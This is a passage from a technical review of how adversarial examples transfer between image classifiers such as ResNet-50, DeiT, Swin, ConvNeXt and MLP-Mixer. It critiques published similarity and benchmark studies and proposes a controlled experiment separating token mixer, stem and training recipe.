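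Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, which have about 25 and 22 million weights. After 100 epochs each, the networks reached 76.9% and 76.8% accuracy. ResNet-50 was first trained with plain SGD and no strong augmentation, while DeiT-S was trained with AdamW, RandAugment, mixup and CutMix. They then applied parts of one network's recipe to the other.

Two of these swaps removed an apparent advantage of the transformer. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 26.4% accuracy and DeiT-S kept 35.5%. Replacing ResNet-50's ReLU with the GELU used in DeiT-S raised its accuracy to the same 35.5%. Against an attack that pastes textured patches onto the image, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 19.7% and DeiT-S kept 47.7%, but adding CutMix alone raised ResNet-50 to 49.1%. CutMix can make a network more robust to this patch attack but, going by the results above, a worse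 source for transfer attacks.

ConvNeXt took both GELU and CutMix from transformers, and the two could have opposite effects on how well adversarial examples made on ConvNeXt transfer to other models. As a smoother activation, GELU should make the loss smoother and help transfer, while CutMix reduces gradient similarity, which could hurt it. ConvNeXt's published transfer rates reflect both effects combined.

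Shao and colleagues used public weights tuned by each network's designers rather than a common training recipe, because a single setting can favour one architecture. Bai and colleagues' own experiments partly support this concern. Adversarial training with ResNet-50's recipe lowered DeiT-S's clean accuracy by 6.6 points, and adversarial training of ResNet-50 with AdamW collapsed. Researchers who use a shared recipe may therefore be comparing a well-trained network with a badly trained one.

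The ResNets that Liu and colleagues and Trockman and Kolter trained with modern recipes leave the same gap, because the published comparisons concern accuracy.

Ordinary training is less fragile than adversarial training, so the missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with all eight combinations of RandAugment, mixup and CutMix, and its accuracy stayed between 75.7% and 77.5%. Testing adversarial examples from those eight networks on DeiT-S, Swin and ConvNeXt would show whether training a ResNet with a transformer's augmentation makes its adversarial examples transfer better to transformers, or only makes them transfer less well to all three models.

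## Estimating which design choices predict transfer across many models

Few groups have trained networks that differ in only one design choice, so the main alternative is to measure transfer between many public networks and look for patterns. Design choices that usually occur together are hard to separate no matter how many networks a study includes.

### Transfer as a measure of similarity

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures Based on Input Gradient Transferability*, took this approach with 69 ImageNet classifiers from the timm library. They call two networks similar if adversarial examples transfer easily between them. Let $r_{AB}$ be the transfer rate from $A$ to $B$ in percent, corrected for both networks' clean errors. The similarity score is

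$$s(A,B)=\log\,\max\left\{\varepsilon_s,\ \frac{r_{AB}+r_{BA}}{2}\right\}$$

where $\varepsilon_s$ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite when nothing transfers. A pair whose examples always transfer scores log 100, or about 4.6. The average over the 69 networks is 2.73, which corresponds to a transfer rate of about 15%.

The attack was 50-step PGD at 8/255 on 5,000 validation images. On a sample of eight networks, AutoAttack scores correlated with the PGD scores at 0.98, and restricting PGD to low frequencies gave similar results.

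Hwang and colleagues kept only networks with 79% to 83% accuracy and excluded those trained with extra data or distillation. This selection removes some of the training differences that complicate other comparisons. For example, the original ResNet-50 has 76.1% accuracy, so the ResNet-50 in the study must have used a newer training recipe. The accuracy range also excludes Mixer-B/16 (76.5%), leaving two ResMLPs and gMLP-S to represent the MLP networks.

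### Which networks group together

Hwang and colleagues then sorted the networks into ten groups by spectral clustering, which looks for sets of networks with high pairwise scores. The table shows the groups most relevant to this report.

| Networks in the group | Typical features |
| --- | --- |
| DeiT-S, DeiT-B, ViT-S/16, ConViT-B, CrossViT-B, ResMLP-S24, gMLP-S | 16×16 patches |
| Swin-T and a variant of it, NesT-T, two Twins networks, CoaT-Lite, ConvNeXt-T, ResMLP-B24 | 4×4 patches (8×8 in ResMLP-B24) |
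| PiT-S, PiT-B, Visformer-S, two XCiTs, TNT-S, HaloRegNetZ | Various stems, mostly with attention |
| ResNet-50 and eleven other convolutional networks | Mostly 7×7 convolution stem, ReLU, BatchNorm |
| ConvMixer-1536/20, PoolFormer-M48, ResNeSt-50, three other convolutional networks | Mostly convolutional stems |
| ViT-B/32, a ResNet–ViT hybrid, five convolutional networks | No common stem |

ConvNeXt-T is in Swin-T's group rather than ResNet-50's, which agrees with the results of Zheng and colleagues for ConvNeXt as a target. The two ResMLPs are in different groups, although both mix tokens with a single linear layer. The model with 16×16 patches is grouped with the plain ViTs, while ResMLP-B24, which uses 8×8 patches, is grouped with Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T. This suggests that patch size matters more than the token mixer, but ResMLP-B24 is also much larger than the other ResMLP.

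ConvMixer fits the patch explanation less well, because it has 7×7 patches but is grouped with networks that have overlapping stems. The earlier ConvMixer test also gave mixed results. None of the eight networks that Hwang and colleagues label as hybrids is grouped with either the plain ViTs or ResNet-50.

The groups reflect only tendencies, because Hwang and colleagues chose the number of groups, the method must put every network in one, and they describe the block pattern in the full table of scores as weak. The group that combines ViT-B/32 with five convolutional networks may just contain the networks that didn't fit in any other group.

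### The regression on design components

Hwang and colleagues described each network by 13 components to find out which design choices are associated with similarity. They recorded which components differed in each of the 2,346 pairs, then fitted a gradient-boosted regression, a sum of 500 decision trees, to predict each pair's similarity score from these differences. To measure each component's importance, they shuffled its values and recorded how much the predictions changed.

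Base architecture, labeled "CNN", "Transformer", "MLP-Mixer", "Hybrid" or "NAS" (a design found by automated search), was the most important of the 13 components. The stem and the input resolution mattered about as much as normalization, activation and the presence of attention layers. Depthwise and grouped convolution mattered little. The components do not include training choices. The paper shows the importances in a bar chart without printing their values.

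The main difficulty is that the components occur together. All ten networks labelled as transformers use LayerNorm and GELU. Of the 39 labelled as convolutional, only ConvNeXt-T uses LayerNorm alone, only ConvNeXt-T, ConvMixer and PoolFormer use GELU, and only ConvNeXt-T and ConvMixer cut the image into separate patches. When two components nearly always change together, the trees can get the same information from either one. Shuffling one then barely worsens their predictions, and the split of importance between the two depends on details of the fit. Base architecture may have ranked first partly because it also carries information about the other features transformers share.

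Some of input resolution's importance in predicting transfer may come from how transfer is measured rather than from the networks. When two networks take images of different sizes, Hwang and colleagues resize the adversarial example, which can weaken the perturbation.

Several labels are also doubtful. The component list gives ConvMixer and ResMLP-B24 a shrinking grid, although both keep it constant. PiT-S is labeled a transformer and PiT-B a hybrid, although they are two sizes of the same design. BoTNet-26, a ResNet with attention layers, is labeled convolutional. Earlier comparisons suggested that a constant grid may cause shared weaknesses. ConvMixer is one of the few networks that could separate the effect of the grid from that of attention, so with ConvMixer mislabeled, the regression is weak evidence about whether the grid matters.

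The symmetric score also hides the direction of transfer. In the 2021 table by Benz and colleagues, ViT-B's examples fool ResNet-50 on 26.6% of images and ResNet-50's fool ViT-B on 9.3%. The pair would score log 18, the same as one with 18% in both directions. In terms of the row, column and pair effects defined earlier, the average inside the logarithm is

$$\frac{r_{AB}+r_{BA}}{2} = m+\frac{a_A+b_A}{2}+\frac{a_B+b_B}{2}+\frac{c_{AB}+c_{BA}}{2}$$

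A network that is both a strong source and an easy target will therefore score as similar to every other network, whether or not they share weaknesses. Hwang and colleagues also computed a one-sided score that takes less computation because it uses examples made on only one network of each pair. It correlates with the full score at 0.82, so each score leaves about a third of the variation in the other unexplained.

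Feature importance measures how a fitted model's predictions change when someone scrambles a label. Even with perfect labels and a separate score for each direction, it would not measure a causal effect, such as how transfer would change if a designer replaced LayerNorm with BatchNorm and retrained the network.

### How much of the similarity comes from training?

Hwang and colleagues studied training separately by comparing versions of ResNet-50 with each other, and likewise versions of ViT-S. The table gives the average score, with the corresponding transfer rate in parentheses.

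| What differs between the versions | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random seed | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Learning rate, weight decay or schedule | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training regime | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

The training regimes for ResNet-50 include cutout, mixup, CutMix, several modern recipes and pretraining on a very large set of unlabelled images. Those for ViT-S include distillation and three kinds of self-supervised training. Hwang and colleagues conclude that training matters less than architecture, because even these pairs score higher than the average of 2.73 for the 69 networks.

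The same numbers support a less confident reading. Two ResNet-50s trained under different regimes score 0.96 lower than two that differ only in their seed, while the average pair among the 69 networks scores 1.50 lower. Training alone can therefore account for a drop nearly two thirds as large for ResNet-50, and about half as large for ViT-S. These regimes vary more than those of the 69 networks, which exaggerates the role of training. But the 69 networks also differ in their training recipes, so the 1.50 drop isn't purely an effect of architecture.

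A small check by Hwang and colleagues favours architecture as a predictor of transfer. They later added a distilled DeiT-S and a second ResNeXt-50 with weights from a different library, and each was assigned to the same group as its undistilled or original counterpart.

### Mixer and ConvNeXt in TA-Bench

In TA-Bench, the 2023 benchmark by Li and colleagues, ten networks serve as both sources and targets, including Mixer-B and ConvNeXt-B, and another 15 serve only as targets. The paper averages most results over all of a source's targets. It reports results for individual targets only when the source is ResNet-50, ViT-B or ResNet-152, so the transfer rates from Mixer-B and ConvNeXt-B to each target aren't available.

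The next table gives average transfer rates in percent at 8/255 for eight of the ten sources. The strong attack combines momentum with random noise, resizing, shifting and removal of parts of the perturbation.

| Source | I-FGSM, nine other networks | Strong attack, nine other networks | Strong attack, 15 further targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 12.2 | 64.3 | 47.6 |
| VGG-19 | 8.8 | 51.7 | 42.9 |
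| ConvNeXt-B | 11.7 | 66.4 | 57.5 |
| Swin-B | 5.2 | 54.8 | 51.3 |
| ViT-B | 9.7 | 67.3 | 57.9 |
| DeiT-B | 9.7 | 63.4 | 51.2 |
| BEiT-B | 10.4 | 66.3 | 57.7 |
| Mixer-B | 5.6 | 53.4 | 32.6 |

ConvNeXt-B is among the best sources in every column, while Mixer-B is again a weak one. ConvNeXt-B also beats Swin-B in every column, although the two have similar layouts. This could reflect an advantage of convolution over attention, but ConvNeXt-B's lead depends on the attack. With a version of the strong attack that favours the gradient through skip connections, Swin-B's rate on the 15 further targets is slightly higher, at 68.1% against 66.5% for ConvNeXt-B. Adding LinBP, which treats some activation functions as linear when computing gradients, raises ConvNeXt-B's average on the other nine networks to 81.2% but lowers Mixer-B's to 17.3%.

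Training also affects transfer. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B have the same architecture, but their average rates are 64.1%, 81.4% and 75.3% when the self-ensemble attack is added to the strong attack. Li and colleagues take such differences as a sign that the training procedure can be crucial. The 17-point spread among these three models is larger than the gap between ViT-B and Mixer-B in the table's middle column.

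For targets, we can compare two sources using the skip-connection version of the attack. The last column again shows the change in the odds of success.

| Target | From ResNet-50 (%) | From ViT-B (%) | Odds multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-19 | 97.3 | 71.7 | 0.07 |
| Inception-v3 | 92.1 | 63.6 | 0.15 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 70.6 | 62.8 | 0.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 71.5 | 66.3 | 0.8 |
| Mixer-B | 61.3 | 74.1 | 1.8 |
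| DeiT-B | 52.4 | 71.2 | 2.3 |
| Swin-B | 52.3 | 76.7 | 3.0 |
| BEiT-B | 63.2 | 84.4 | 3.2 |

Mixer-B responds to the change of source like the transformers, but less strongly, which fits the earlier evidence that it shares weaknesses with ViTs. ConvNeXt-B responds like EfficientNetV2-M and unlike Swin-B. However, the grouping by Hwang and colleagues and the results for ConvNeXt-L both put ConvNeXt close to Swin. The three studies used different sizes of ConvNeXt and different attacks, and Li and colleagues did not exclude networks with extra pretraining. Whether ConvNeXt behaves like Swin as a target therefore seems to depend on which versions of the two a study uses.

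### Predicting transfer from internal similarity

The score by Hwang and colleagues requires running the attacks, so it can't predict their outcome. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tried a measure that needs no attack. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two layers respond to the same set of images. Let $K$ be a table of how similar one layer's responses are for each pair of images, and $L$ the same table for a layer in the other network, both centred. Then

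$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\langle K,L\rangle}{\|K\|\,\|L\|}$$

which is 1 when the two layers treat the same images as alike. Klause and Bunzel also tried averaging it only over layers at similar relative depths.

Klause and Bunzel tested 20 convolutional networks, from AlexNet to RegNet, but no Mixer, transformer or ConvNeXt. The similarity scores varied little, from 0.32 to 0.57. They trained a decision tree on 80% of the data to predict the transfer rate from each pair's similarity and the number of layers in both networks. They then counted how many predictions on the remaining data were within one percentage point of the measured rate.

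| Attacks | Untargeted (%) | Targeted (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box (no gradients) | 74 | 96 |
| C&W | 71 | 91 |
| White-box | 4 | 3 |
| All | 4 | 8 |

The accuracy of over 90% in the paper's abstract therefore applies only to targeted black-box and C&W attacks. For white-box attacks as a whole, which include PGD and FGSM, the tree did worse than always guessing the average rate. The attacks it predicted well have nearly constant rates, with standard deviations of about three points, which makes them easier to predict within one point. But low variation can't fully explain the accuracy, because the tree reached only about 35% on a larger set of low-variation attacks.

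The tree may also have learned little from similarity. The number of layers largely identifies a network, so the tree could use other pairs in the training data to memorize how easy each target is to fool. Testing the tree on networks excluded entirely from training, and comparing it with a tree that receives only the layer counts, would show what CKA adds.

The reported success rates are puzzling. Targeted PGD transfers 75% of the time and untargeted PGD 46%, though targeted attacks are normally much harder to transfer. The minimal-change attacks C&W and DeepFool transfer 92% to 93% of the time, more often than they are reported to fool the source (87%). In the ConvMixer test, a similar minimal attack almost never transferred. These figures would make more sense as the targets' accuracy under attack. In that case, the paper's conclusion that larger networks are easier targets would be reversed,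 but the tree's prediction errors would stay the same.

Building on this work, Cox and Bunzel (2025) propose a testing procedure in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*. A new network is attacked from at least one source with high CKA similarity to it and one with low, with suggested thresholds of about 0.55 and 0.35. The paper includes no new measurements. Using varied sources is sensible in any case, but it isn't yet clear that CKA is a good way to choose them.

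### An experiment that would separate the factors

Even a careful analysis of public networks can be misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20% of adversarial examples transfer between networks that share neither a training recipe nor a token mixer. Sharing a recipe adds 20 percentage points, and sharing a token mixer adds 5. The source is a convolutional network trained with an old recipe.

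| Target (invented) | Transfer rate (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Convolution, old recipe | 20 + 20 + 5 = 45 |
| Convolution, new recipe | 20 + 5 = 25 |
| Attention, old recipe | 20 + 20 = 40 |
| Attention, new recipe | 20 |

If all public convolutional networks use the old recipe and all attention networks use the new one, a researcher sees only the 45% and the 20%. The token mixer then appears to account for the whole 25-point gap, when it actually accounts for 5 points. Adding the recipe to a regression doesn't help, because effects of 25 points for the token mixer and 0 for the recipe fit the data exactly as well as effects of 5 and 20.

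Now suppose one convolutional network with the new recipe becomes available. Its size makes it unusually hard to fool, so its rate is 15% instead of 25%. The regression can now separate the two effects, but both estimates are wrong. The recipe appears to add 45 − 15 = 30 points, and sharing a token mixer appears to reduce transfer by 5 points. ConvNeXt-T is in a similar position because it is the only convolutional network among the 69 with LayerNorm alone.

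A better design would train every combination of three token mixers (attention, an MLP over positions and depthwise convolution), two stems (16×16 patches and overlapping convolutions that produce the same grid) and two training recipes (plain and heavily augmented). Training each of the 12 combinations with four random seeds would give 48 networks and 2,256 ordered pairs. The channel mixing, depth, width and training data should stay the same throughout. Matched-recipe studies show that one setting can suit some architectures badly, so the researchers should tune the learning rate for each combination on clean accuracy before measuring transfer.

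If $r_{st}$ is now the transfer rate as a fraction, the analysis could fit

$$\log\frac{r_{st}}{1-r_{st}} = m+a_s+b_t+\gamma_1 T_{st}+\gamma_2 P_{st}+\gamma_3 R_{st}+e_{st}$$

where $T_{st}$, $P_{st}$ and $R_{st}$ are 1 if the source and target share a token mixer, a stem or a recipe, and 0 otherwise. The remainder is $e_{st}$. A value of $\gamma_1 = 0.7$ would mean that sharing a token mixer doubles the odds of transfer, after allowing for how strong the source is and how weak the target is. Averaging $a_s$ over all networks with attention, and again over those with an MLP, would show which token mixer makes the better source, and averaging $b_t$ would do the same for targets. A patch stem might matter only in combination with attention, so the fit should also include such combinations.

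Pairs of networks that differ only in their random seed would show how much transfer to expect when the designs match, and how much the rates vary by chance. The 2,256 rates come from only 48 networks, so error estimates should come from resampling entire networks instead of individual pairs. The researchers should repeat the measurements with I-FGSM and a stronger attack, at several step counts and at perturbation limits of 4/255 and 16/255, because each of these choices can change the ranking of source networks.

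Awad and colleagues have done part of this for adversarial training, but they tested only a chosen subset of the pairs among their 72 models because they judged that the full grid would take too much compute and be too hard to interpret. Even the full grid would not separate the effects of token mixer, stem and size, because each architecture has its own combination of them. The attacks should take a manageable amount of compute with 48 small networks, since each source has to produce its adversarial examples only once per attack setting and every target can then classify the same images.

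The most useful extension would be to vary the grid, because a constant grid could explain many of the similarities between ViTs and MLP networks. Including a shrinking grid would double the combinations to 24, but using two seeds for each instead of four would keep the total at 48 networks.
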